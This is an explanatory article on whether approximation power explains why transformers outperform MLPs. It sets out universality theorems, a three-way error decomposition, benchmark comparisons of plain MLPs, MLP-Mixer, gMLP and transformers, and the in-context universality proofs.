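# Does approximation power explain why transformers outperform MLPs?

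## Transformers, MLPs and three reasons why a model can fail

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of data such as words, parts of words or patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture of large language models. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is older and simpler. It consists of layers of artificial neurons, each of which takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. Transformers outperform MLPs on language and many other tasks.

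It is not fully settled why transformers outperform MLPs. In *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, Kratsios and Furuya (2025) proved that suitably built MLPs can approximate the same very broad class of functions as transformers, and so argued against explaining the gap by functions that only transformers can represent. An MLP might instead have to be impractically large, need far more examples, tend to learn the wrong function, or fail to train properly. To compare these explanations, we need an exact description of both architectures and a way to sort the causes of a trained model's errors.

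### The two architectures

Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases. Between layers, a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, acts on every number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = A_1\,\rho(A_0x + b_0) + b_1,$$

where $\rho$ is the activation function, and training adjusts the entries of $A_0$, $A_1$, $b_0$ and $b_1$. Deeper networks repeat the same step. In the general formula that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use for their review of the theory, the size of the input is fixed from the start, because the first matrix needs one column for each input number.

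An MLP has no built-in way of dividing its input into tokens. To feed it a text of $n$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers, we join the vectors end to end into a single vector of $nd$ numbers. A network that takes its whole input this way is a plain MLP, which many papers call a fully connected or feedforward network.

A transformer keeps the tokens apart and lets them exchange information through an operation called attention. Three learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ turn each token into a query, a key and a value. To update a token $x$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $x_j$ in the context $X$, converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

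$$\mathrm{Att}(X,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\left(\langle Qx,Kx_j\rangle/\sqrt{k}\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\exp\left(\langle Qx,Kx_\ell\rangle/\sqrt{k}\right)}\,Vx_j .$$

Here $k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel and combines their outputs with one more matrix. Models that predict the next token also mask out all later tokens. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the averaging weights depend on the input tokens. In a plain MLP, by contrast, the weight between an input number and a neuron is the same for every input.

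The sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of the tokens in the context, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position code to each token before the first layer.

After attention comes an MLP. Vaswani and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2,$$

and it acts on each token separately, with the same weights at every position. In their original model a token had 512 dimensions and the hidden layer of this MLP had 2,048. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, call these MLPs "context-free", since the output for a token depends on that token alone. Every transformer layer thus contains an MLP, and tokens affect one another only through attention. The comparison is between two ways of mixing tokens: averaging them with weights that depend on their content, or passing all of them at once through fully connected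 layers. (Token-mixing MLPs such as MLP-Mixer lie in between. They have no attention, but apply one MLP to every token with shared weights and another across token positions.)

### Counting the weights

The choice greatly affects the number of weights. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each with 1,000 dimensions, a plain MLP receives a million numbers. If its first layer has 4,000 neurons, that layer alone needs 4 billion weights, one for each pair of input number and neuron.

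In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) count about $12d^2$ weights in one transformer block, which consists of attention and the MLP that follows it. The query, key, value and output matrices have $d^2$ entries each, and the MLP's two $d \times 4d$ matrices add $8d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, the block has about 12 million weights, less than a three-hundredth of the number in the standalone MLP's first layer. Newer models often need fewer because several query heads share one set of keys and values. If $g$ query heads share each set, attention takes $2(1+1/g)d^2$ weights instead of $4d^2$ (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025).

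None of these figures depends on the length of the text. If the context doubles to 2,000 tokens, the transformer block still has 12 million weights, while the MLP's first layer grows to 8 billion. (Transformers that learn a separate vector for each position add 1,000 weights per position, once for the whole model.) A plain MLP also accepts only one input length. An MLP built for 1,000 tokens has no weights for token 1,001, and shorter texts need padding. Furuya and colleagues point out that the attention formula is defined for any number of tokens.

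One could shrink the MLP by narrowing its first layer, but not by much. With a budget of 12 million weights, the layer could have only 12 neurons, so all the information about the text would have to pass through 12 numbers.

The transformer block does roughly three times as much arithmetic as the MLP's first layer with a tiny fraction of the weights, because it uses each weight once per token. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 26 million operations per token for a forward pass through the block, or 26 billion for the whole text. The MLP's first layer uses each of its 4 billion weights once, which takes about 8 billion operations. The transformer's weight sharing matters for learning as well as storage. If a useful pattern turns up at position 3 during training, the shared weights can apply it at position 700. A plain MLP has separate weights for the two positions and must learn the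 pattern at each.

### Functions of a context and a query

An in-context function takes a context and a query and returns a prediction. Furuya and colleagues write it as $G(X,x)$, where $X$ is the collection of tokens in the context and $x$ is the query token. Even a single attention layer is an in-context function. In a language model, the context is the text so far and the query is the token from which the model predicts the next one.

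In-context learning is the ability to solve a new task from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, test it with a regression problem. The input is a list of pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_L,y_L)$ and a query $x_q$, and a hidden set of coefficients relates each $y$ to its $x$. The coefficients change from one input to the next, so memorising one set does not help with other inputs.

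A version with single numbers and no noise shows what the network has to do. Given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4, the right answer is 12, because the hidden rule is "multiply by 3". Given (1, 5), (2, 10) and the same query, the answer is 20. One formula covers both cases:

$$G = x_q\cdot\frac{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

This is the query times the least-squares estimate of the multiplier. A network that computes it learns a new rule from each input without changing its weights. The function itself is an ordinary one that takes five numbers and returns one.

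### What universal approximation guarantees

That makes an older body of theory relevant. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate essentially any function of practical interest, given enough hidden neurons. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1992), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Non-Polynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact condition on the activation function $\sigma$. Take any continuous function $f$ of $m$ numbers, any closed and bounded region, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some finite number $N$ of neurons, with suitable weights, satisfies

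$$\left|\,f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\beta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x-\theta_j)\right|<\varepsilon$$

everywhere in the region. For the well-behaved activation functions that they consider, this holds if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

Polynomials fail because adding neurons cannot raise the degree of the sum above that of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ has degree 3, every term is a polynomial of degree at most 3, and so is the total. For ReLU with a single input, the approximation works because the difference of two shifted ReLUs is a ramp that is flat, rises, and is flat again. Adding ramps of different heights gives a chain of straight segments, which can follow any continuous curve as closely as one likes if the segments are short enough.

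The least-squares formula above is continuous wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not both zero, so an MLP can approximate it to any desired accuracy on any closed and bounded region that avoids that case. Tong and Pehlevan note in a footnote that universal approximation suggests MLPs may be able to learn in context, "though at uncertain cost". Treating the context as an unordered collection of pairs requires a further argument, which Furuya and colleagues gave for transformers and Kratsios and Furuya gave for MLPs. The property they proved is called in-context universality.

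The classical theorem does not establish how many units a given accuracy requires, as Hornik and colleagues state plainly. Later work has derived rates at which error falls as networks grow, and these can be discouraging. Jiao and colleagues cite Dmitry Yarotsky's bound for ReLU networks, in which the error for a function of $m$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives falls roughly as the number of parameters to the power $-s/m$. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires multiplying the number of parameters by about $2^{m/s}$. With $s=1$, this factor is 1,024 for ten inputs and has more than 300,000 digits for the million inputs in the example above.

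This guarantee covers every function of that smoothness, including very irregular ones, and the functions that matter in practice surely have more structure. Andrew Barron showed that, for functions meeting a condition on their Fourier transform, the error shrinks with the number of neurons at a rate whose exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. Whether size is a real obstacle for MLPs therefore depends on what kind of function is needed to model language, which universality does not establish.

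The theorem also gives no method for finding good weights from examples; it proves only that they exist. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues concluded from their result that if an MLP fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not fully determine.

### Three sources of error

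Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give a sharper version of that diagnosis. They start from the excess error, which is a model's expected error on new data minus that of the best possible predictor, $f^*$. Unpredictability in the data itself drops out, since it limits $f^*$ as well. Let $F$ be the family of functions that an architecture of a given size can compute. Write $f^*_F$ for the best function in the family, $f_n$ for the one with the lowest error on $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ for the one that training actually returns. With $E(\cdot)$ for expected error on new data, and averaging over the random choice of training examples, the excess error is

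$$\underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Suppose the best possible predictor has an error of 2.0. The best MLP of a certain size reaches 2.1, the one that best fits the training set reaches 2.6, and the trained MLP reaches 3.0. Then 0.1 of the excess is approximation error, 0.5 is estimation error and 0.4 is optimisation error. A larger network would reduce the approximation error, more data would reduce the estimation error, and longer or better training would reduce the optimisation error.

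The rival accounts of the transformer's advantage differ over where the MLP's extra error arises. Kratsios and Furuya's proof concerns approximation error. Both architectures are universal, so a large enough network of either kind can make this error as small as one likes, but their errors could still differ at sizes that someone could build. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on tasks that transformers solve with a size logarithmic in the length of the input, while feedforward networks need polynomial size. Their own argument is about estimation error. They prove that feedforward networks have a higher sample complexity on some tasks, meaning that they need more examples than transformers to reach a given test error, "even with infinite compute". Accounts based on optimisation hold that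 good weights exist and the data would be enough to identify them, but training diverges, stalls or runs out of time before finding them.

A larger family $F$ has a lower approximation error but, as Bottou and Bousquet note, a higher estimation error, so an MLP with 4 billion weights in its first layer might need more training data. The weight count alone does not prove that it would. Jiao and colleagues review results that bound estimation error using the magnitude of the weights instead of their number, which can give useful guarantees even when a network has more parameters than training examples.

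We cannot measure the three parts separately on a trained model, because we can only test $\tilde f_n$. The training error gives a clue, though. If it is high, the network is too small or training did not find good enough weights. If it is low but the error on new data is high, the problem is estimation.

### Where inductive bias comes in

Many explanations of the gap rely on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to favour some functions among the many that fit the data. The usual example is the convolutional network for images, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture and so favours local patterns that can occur anywhere. A fully connected network lacks this bias. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses "inductive bias" only for the effect of the architecture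 and calls the effect of the optimiser "implicit bias".

The split has no separate term for inductive bias. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that a single function $f_n$ fits the training data best, but large networks usually violate this assumption. Suppose a network trains on the multiplication task above, and the hidden multiplier is always a whole number from 1 to 10. A network that computes the least-squares formula makes no errors in training, and neither does one that stores the ten multipliers and picks whichever fits the context. If the multiplier in a new context is 12, only the first network gets it right. Both fit the training data equally well, so inductive bias determines which one training produces, and its effect appears as estimation error.

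Inductive bias also affects how quickly training finds a good fit. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, grants that most networks can approximate most functions, and says their biases instead affect how many training steps they need and how well they generalise. An explanation based on inductive bias can therefore be the same as one based on sample complexity or optimisation, put in different terms.

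Paren trained transformers and MLPs to learn parities, labels that depend on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. The transformers handled noisy labels better than the MLPs but had more trouble with complex parities, and Paren attributes both results to a stronger preference for simple functions. With large training sets, the transformers' accuracy stayed low even on the training data, which suggests an optimisation problem. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different regularisation and learning rates, so the contrast may not be due to architecture alone.

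## How large the gap is on language and images

Plain MLPs and transformers differ in several ways at once, so comparing the two does not show which difference matters. Token-mixing MLPs fall between them, sharing weights across tokens as a transformer does but combining tokens with fixed weights as a plain MLP does. A large gap between plain and token-mixing MLPs would point to weight sharing, and a large gap between token-mixing MLPs and transformers would point to mixing that depends on the input. On images, nearly all of the gap lies between plain and token-mixing MLPs, while on text the split depends heavily on the task.

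### Plain MLPs on images

When Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann wrote *Scaling MLPs* (2023), they could not find any published results for a plain MLP trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and fed all 12,288 numbers into networks of up to 124 million parameters. Their best design also used normalisation and residual connections (shortcuts around each block), which help training but contain no information about images.

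After 5,000 passes through ImageNet, a plain MLP classified 31.7% of the test images correctly. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that worked at full resolution, reached 69.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the MLP scored 75.4% and ResNet-18 scored 93.2%.

More data helped a lot. Bachmann and colleagues pre-trained their networks on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with some 11,000 classes, then fine-tuned them on each benchmark. The 124-million-parameter MLP now scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, but still only 43.3% on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised the ImageNet score to 51.5%. Bachmann and colleagues took this as a sign that MLPs have trouble locating the object in the picture. That makes sense, because a network without weight sharing has to learn what a dog looks like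 separately for each place a dog might appear.

Data augmentation (here, randomly flipping, cropping and blending the training images) partly makes up for this. A 74-million-parameter MLP pre-trained on the 12 million images reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and 69.9% without it. The second result is lower than that of an MLP trained only on CIFAR-10 with augmentation.

The MLPs' error fell as a power law in compute, as it does for transformers, but the best balance between data and parameters was different. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the ideal number of training examples grows as compute to the power 0.65, and the ideal number of parameters as compute to the power 0.35. For transformers, both exponents are about 0.5. With ten times the compute, an MLP should have about 2.2 times the parameters and train on about 4.5 times the data, while for a transformer both should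 grow by a factor of about 3.2.

### MLP-Mixer and gMLP on images

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, took over much of the design of the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. They removed the attention and put a second MLP in its place. The input to each layer is a table $X$ with one row for each of $S$ patches and one column for each of $C$ features, or channels. The layer computes

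$$U_{*,i}=X_{*,i}+W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)_{*,i}\big),\qquad Y_{j,*}=U_{j,*}+W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LN}(U)_{j,*}\big),$$

where LN is a normalisation step and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The formula on the left takes one column at a time, so it combines the values of a single feature across all patches. The formula on the right takes one row at a time and does the job of the MLP in a transformer layer. All columns share $W_1$ and $W_2$, and all rows share $W_3$ and $W_4$.

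This sharing greatly reduces the number of weights in the layer. In the B/16 model, which has 196 patches of 768 features each, the matrices that mix patches have about 150,000 weights and those that mix features have about 4.7 million. A fully connected layer from the whole table to another of the same size would need 22.7 billion weights.

Trained only on ImageNet, Mixer-B/16 scored 76.4% and the corresponding ViT scored 79.7%. The table shows these results alongside those of the plain MLPs.

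| Training data | Plain MLP | Mixer-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 31.7% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 43.3% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

Larger Mixers came closer to ViT as the training data grew. At the "L/16" size, Mixer trailed ViT by 4.4 percentage points with ImageNet, 1.6 with ImageNet-21k and 0.8 with JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. After training on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer scored 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for the largest ViT, and took less than half as much computing time to train.

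Tolstikhin and colleagues also found that Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 reached very similar losses on the ImageNet training set. Mixer could fit the data about as well as ViT, and did so in training, but it generalised less well. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, this part of the gap is mostly estimation error, which is consistent with the gap shrinking with more data.

A different token-mixing MLP removed most of the remaining deficit even without extra data. Liu, Dai and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, designed gMLP, which mixes tokens with one matrix and then multiplies. Each block splits its features into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

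$$s(Z)=Z_1\odot(WZ_2+b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The matrix $W$ has one weight for each pair of positions and, as in Mixer, does not change with the input. At the start of training, $W$ is close to zero and $b$ is one, so each token passes through almost unaffected by the others, and mixing develops gradually.

The multiplication, known as gating, brings gMLP a little closer to attention. In Mixer's token-mixing step, patch 7 contributes to patch 3 in a way that takes no account of the other features of patch 3. In gMLP, the content of patch 3 scales whatever arrives from elsewhere. But the weight between the two patches still depends only on their positions, whereas attention computes it by comparing their contents. (HyperMixer goes further and generates the mixing weights from the input, as *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for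 Masked Language Modeling* (2026) explains in an overview of models without attention.)

On ImageNet without extra data, the largest gMLP reached 81.6% accuracy with 73 million parameters. DeiT-B, a Vision Transformer with a better training recipe than the original, reached 81.8% with 86 million parameters and slightly more arithmetic per image. Attention made almost no difference to image classification at this scale.

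*On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) merges attention and the MLP that follows it into a single module by adding an activation function inside the attention layer. At about 20 million parameters, the merged model scored 67.1% on ImageNet and the standard ViT scored 53.6%. At about 300 million parameters, both scored 77%. This suggests that a transformer can manage without separate MLP layers. Both models mix tokens by attention, so the comparison does not test whether fixed mixing would do as well. The merged model's advantage at the smaller size is also doubtful, because the standard ViT was weak. Liu and colleagues list a DeiT of nearly the same size at 79.8%.

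### Plain MLPs on text

The first neural language model, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003, was a plain MLP. It joined the vectors of the last few words end to end to predict the next word. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, rebuilt it with modern methods and compared it with a transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

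The transformer, with 148 million parameters, had a perplexity of 25.0, while a 16-layer MLP of about the same size had 41.9. Sun and Iyyer then gave the MLP a rough summary of the text before its window, made of weighted averages of the word vectors, and its perplexity fell to 31.7. That version is not quite a plain MLP, because the averaging reuses the same weights along the text.

Sun and Iyyer also trained both models on contexts of 3 to 50 tokens, this time without the summaries. The MLP had lower perplexity than the transformer when the context was shorter than about 20 tokens. With longer contexts, it levelled off at around 40 while the transformer kept improving. They also lowered the transformer's perplexity slightly, from 25.0 to 24.1, by replacing its first attention layer with a layer that joins neighbouring tokens as the MLP does.

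A plain MLP comes much closer here than on images, and one likely reason is that a language model of this kind already shares weights to a large extent. The same network predicts every word of the text, and each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Each position has its own weights only within the window. An MLP image classifier doesn't share weights this way, because it processes the whole picture once.

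The gap was widest where the answer lay far back in the text. In the LAMBADA test, a model must guess the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read more than the final sentence. The MLP, with a window of 15 tokens and the summaries, got 0.4% right, against 30.6% for the transformer. On ordinary passages, the scores were 30.5% and 35.8%. Much of the MLP's failure must come from its short window, so the test does not show that an MLP given the whole passage would do as badly.

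### Token-mixing MLPs on text

Liu and colleagues tested Mixer and gMLP on masked language modelling, the training task of Google's transformer BERT. The model fills in missing words using the words on both sides. The first experiments used texts of at most 128 tokens and models with roughly 90 to 110 million parameters.

| Model | How it mixes tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with relative positions | Attention | 4.26 |
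| The same, without content in the attention scores | Fixed weights | 5.64 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed weights | 5.34 |
| gMLP without gating | Fixed weights | 5.14 |
| gMLP | Fixed weights and gating | 4.35 |

The cleanest test of input-dependent mixing compares BERT with and without content in its attention scores. Liu and colleagues kept the architecture but removed the comparison between tokens, so the weights depended only on distance. Perplexity rose by about a third, though a small part of the rise is probably due to the model losing 14 million of its 110 million parameters. Fixed mixing thus hurt performance far more on text than on images. Yet gating in gMLP eliminated nearly all of the increase in perplexity, even though gMLP doesn't compute its mixing weights from the input.

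After fine-tuning, the gap between gMLP and BERT varied by task. gMLP did slightly better at judging whether a film review is positive, and worse on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. It was further behind on SQuAD 2.0, which consists of questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable. After longer training on texts of up to 512 tokens, the base-size gMLP scored 70.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and BERT scored 78.6, although their pre-training perplexities were close (4.28 and 4.17).

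Liu and colleagues suspected that attention helped match words across the two texts. In a question about a passage, the relevant name may be the 5th word of the passage or the 200th. A fixed matrix uses the same position weights for every passage, whereas attention can pick out the name by its content. They therefore added a small attention module to each gMLP block, with one head of size 64 instead of BERT's 12 heads totalling 768.

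| Model | Parameters | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 110M | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| gMLP | 130M | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| gMLP with small attention | 109M | 85.9 | 80.9 |

The hybrid beat the pure gMLP by almost 11 points on SQuAD 2.0 with fewer parameters and less arithmetic, so the gain cannot come from size. On MNLI, the small attention modules mainly linked corresponding words in the two sentences, while the fixed mixing handled most of the other interactions between words.

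Making the model larger could also compensate for the lack of attention. A gMLP with 941 million parameters scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0, just above the 81.0 of a BERT with 336 million, but it needed about three times as much computation.

### Whether the gap grows with scale

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gap between gMLP and the transformer narrowed as the models grew. gMLP had higher perplexity at about 60 million parameters and slightly lower perplexity at about 360 million. On MNLI, it trailed by 3.8 points at the smaller size and 1.7 at the larger.

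Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested MLP-Mixer at up to 2.9 billion parameters and got results less favourable to MLPs. They trained ten architectures, including Mixer and the standard transformer, on the same English web text for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of language tasks. The table gives the pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) for these two and their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks.

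| Approximate size | Loss: transformer | Loss: Mixer | SuperGLUE: transformer | SuperGLUE: Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 2.02 | 2.15 | 65.3 | 55.1 |
| 230M | 1.75 | 1.90 | 74.0 | 58.1 |
| 740M | 1.61 | 1.73 | 78.3 | 47.8 |
| 2.9B | 1.49 | 1.61 | 81.5 | 58.9 |

Mixer's loss stayed 0.12 to 0.15 above the transformer's as the models grew almost fiftyfold. The 2.9-billion-parameter Mixer had the same loss as the 740-million-parameter transformer, so Mixer needed about four times the parameters. But the difference in their SuperGLUE scores grew from 10 points to more than 20.

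Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain those SuperGLUE scores. As Mixer grew from 230 to 740 million parameters, it got better at predicting text, but its SuperGLUE score fell by 10 points. The problem arose in the transfer to new tasks. As in the gMLP tests, many of these tasks require matching one piece of text against another, and Mixer lacks gating as well as attention. The test was also easier for Mixer than it looks, because Tay and colleagues used Mixer only in the half of the model that reads the input and kept attention in the half that writes the output.

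Both studies found that pre-training loss does not show the whole gap, but they differ on whether increasing model size closes it. They used different token-mixing MLPs, kinds of transformer and fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) tested fixed mixing in models that generate text from left to right, as today's large language models do, which neither of those studies did. It trained versions with equal numbers of parameters, about 500 million, on up to 15 billion tokens. One version replaced attention with an MLP that processes each token separately, so no information could pass between tokens. A plain MLP, by contrast, does combine tokens. The version without attention scored close to chance on most of seven language tasks.

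In two other versions, Xue and colleagues computed the attention weights from a fixed sequence, either random vectors or a stretch of ordinary text, so that every input got the same weights. These models kept more than 92% of the average accuracy of standard attention, but random guessing already scores about 40% on these tasks. If standard attention scored 50%, for example, a model with 92% of that would score 46%, only six tenths of the way from chance to standard attention. On WikiText, the version with random vectors had a perplexity of about 300,000, far worse than the 993.5 of the version with no mixing.

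With standard attention restored in every second layer, versions that had failed on their own often matched a full transformer, much as gMLP did with its small attention module.

*Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models* (Badger and Roland, 2026) presents a language model that mixes tokens using fixed weights that depend only on the distance between two tokens. Liu and colleagues had already found that gMLP learns this pattern without being forced to, and that imposing it did no harm. The pattern means that the mixing step shares weights too, since the token three places back gets the same weight at every position. Badger and Roland trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text with contexts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. For the same compute and memory, their model reached a lower loss than Mamba 2 and Hyena, two well-known alternatives to attention designed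 to use less compute on long texts, but it did not match transformers.

However, MLP-Mixer, which uses fixed mixing, learned one synthetic task about ten times faster than a transformer, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026).

### Which change closes the gap

On ImageNet, Mixer-B/16 closes most of the gap between a plain MLP and ViT-B/16. It closes 45 of the 48 points when the models are trained only on ImageNet, and 37 of 41 when they are pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Input-dependent mixing can account for at most the few points that remain, and gMLP's near-tie with DeiT suggests that it accounts for even less.

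Weight sharing may not explain all 45 points. Mixer's images were 224 by 224 pixels, about twelve times as many pixels as the plain MLP's. Mixer also did about a hundred times as much arithmetic per image, because it reused its weights many times.

Tolstikhin and colleagues helped separate these effects by training Mixer on images whose pixels they had scrambled across the whole picture, in the same way for every image. This would not affect a plain MLP, because its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. Mixer's size and compute stayed the same, but its patches became random collections of pixels, so sharing weights between them no longer made sense. Its accuracy fell by about 45%. A good part of Mixer's advantage therefore comes from patches and shared weights that suit the structure of images, not just from extra compute.

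Some weight sharing has little effect on accuracy, however. Tolstikhin and colleagues gave each feature its own token-mixing MLP, which multiplied the number of token-mixing weights by several hundred, and accuracy hardly changed.

We can't do the same subtraction for text, because none of these studies trained a plain MLP, a token-mixing MLP and a transformer on the same data, so we can only estimate roughly what each component contributes. Shared weights and fixed mixing, with gating, are enough to nearly match a transformer's perplexity on short texts with missing words. Attention helps most when a model has to relate two pieces of text whose relevant words can be anywhere, and a small amount of it is enough there. Input-dependent mixing therefore explains a much larger part of the gap for language than for image classification.

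### Unequal comparisons

The fairness of a comparison depends on what it holds equal. Bachmann and colleagues measured how much compute networks of broadly similar size use to process one 64-by-64 image.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 67M | 0.067 billion |
| Mixer | 64M | 19.4 billion |
| ViT | 86M | 23.1 billion |

With equal parameter counts, the transformer does about 350 times as much arithmetic as the plain MLP. The MLP can have hundreds of times as many parameters, or train on far more images, when the two use equal arithmetic. In the text comparisons, the MLP-based models used more arithmetic than the transformers, but the difference was much smaller. The base-size gMLP used 57% more than BERT.

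Plain MLPs have also had far less tuning. Many laboratories have spent years improving transformers, whereas Bachmann and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. Sun and Iyyer's results suggest how much tuning can matter. The 2003 design, enlarged to 221 million parameters, had a perplexity of 128.2 on WikiText-103, while their modern version had 41.9 with two thirds as many parameters. Removing the residual connections from their best model raised its perplexity from 31.7 to 660. The measured gap is therefore an upper estimate of the gap due to architecture, and nobody knows how much it would shrink with more work.

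None of these experiments is close to the scale of a large language model, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a plain MLP that large. Sun and Iyyer's MLPs had at most 221 million parameters and short windows. Longer windows would quickly increase the number of weights. With their word vectors of 410 numbers, a first layer of 2,100 neurons would need about 1.8 billion weights to take in 2,048 tokens. Xue and colleagues used that context length for models with 500 million parameters in total.

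## The proof that MLPs are also universal in context

These experiments measure how far trained MLPs fall behind, but they can't show whether better weights exist. In February 2025, Kratsios and Furuya proved that MLPs are also universal in context, and concluded that the transformer's advantage must come from something other than approximation power. In 2024 it had been reasonable to suspect that transformers win because they can represent functions of a context and a query that no MLP can, since Furuya and colleagues had proved in-context universality for transformers and nobody had done the same for MLPs.

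The two theorems differ in ways that matter for this conclusion. Furuya and colleagues prove that a single transformer works for contexts of every length, whereas Kratsios and Furuya build an MLP that works for only one context size, and their bounds allow it to be enormous.

### Contexts as probability measures

A function of two tokens and a function of three tokens take different numbers of inputs. To treat contexts of all lengths together, Furuya and colleagues describe a context by the share of it that each token makes up. They write a context of $n$ tokens as

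$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{x_i},$$

where $\delta_x$ stands for one unit of mass at the point $x$. If the tokens are single numbers, the context (0, 1) becomes half a unit of mass at 0 and half a unit at 1.

This description drops the order of the tokens and the length of the context. The contexts (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) all become the same measure. Attention without position codes can't distinguish them either, because repeating every token doubles both the numerator and the denominator of its weighted average. The theory therefore doesn't cover functions that count the tokens, and a transformer without position codes can't compute them.

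To say what it means for such a function to be continuous, we need a distance between contexts. Furuya and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution of mass into the other, counting work as mass times distance:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\int |x-y|\,d\pi(x,y).$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving the mass of $\mu$ to match $\nu$. From (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), half a unit of mass moves by 0.1, so the distance is 0.05. From (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), each half moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The distance is also defined between contexts of different lengths. The context (0, 1, 1) has a third of its mass at 0, so getting there from (0, 1) means moving a sixth of a unit from 0 to 1, and the distance is 1/6.

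An in-context function is continuous if small changes in the query and small Wasserstein changes in the context lead to small changes in the output. This is a strong condition for long contexts, because each of $n$ tokens carries only $1/n$ of the mass, so replacing one token barely changes the measure. The average of the tokens is continuous, but the maximum is not. A context of 999 zeros and a single 1 is at distance 0.001 from a context of only zeros, yet the maximum jumps from 0 to 1. A function that looks up one relevant word in an arbitrarily long text is discontinuous for the same reason.

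### Why transformers are universal in context

Furuya and colleagues' theorem starts from a closed and bounded region $\Omega$ of $d$-dimensional tokens and a continuous function $\Lambda$ of a context and a query, with $d'$ output numbers. For every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a transformer $T$ with

$$|T(\mu,x)-\Lambda(\mu,x)|\le\varepsilon$$

for every context $\mu$ and every query $x$ in the region. The same transformer works for two tokens, for two million, and even for a continuous distribution of tokens. Inside it, tokens never have more than $d+3d'$ dimensions and no layer has more than $d'$ attention heads, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Greater accuracy can instead require more layers and larger MLPs between them. The theorem puts no limit on either, and Furuya and colleagues list this as a weakness.

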